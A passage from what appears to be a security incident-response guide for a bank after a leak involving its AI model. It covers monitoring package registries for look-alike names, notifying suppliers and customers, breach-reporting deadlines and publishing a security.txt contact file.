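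5. **Watch public registries.** Staff should search for packages that use the leaked names or close variants, reserve names where they can and report hostile copies. They should look for fake downloads too. This step rests on good evidence of speed, because somebody registered names from the Claude Code leak on the same day, though apparently to protect them. It should continue for months, since an empty package can turn malicious in a later version.

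6. **Tell suppliers and customers.** A supplier needs to know quickly if the leak exposed its keys, endpoints or staff accounts. NCSC-NZ advises putting such reporting duties into contracts. If the bank also provides software to other companies, it can publish a security advisory in a machine-readable format, which CISA says can tell users that a component is vulnerable and that a fix is on the way. Customers need to hear if the leak included their data or if the assistant gave them altered advice. In the EU, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, so the bank may have to send a first notice before it knows the full scope.

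Warnings also have to reach the bank, and many that Wiz sent to AI companies did not reach their recipients. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's inventory has a field for a link to the producer's `security.txt`, a small public file that tells researchers whom to contact. The file costs almost nothing to publish, but somebody at the bank has to read the messages.
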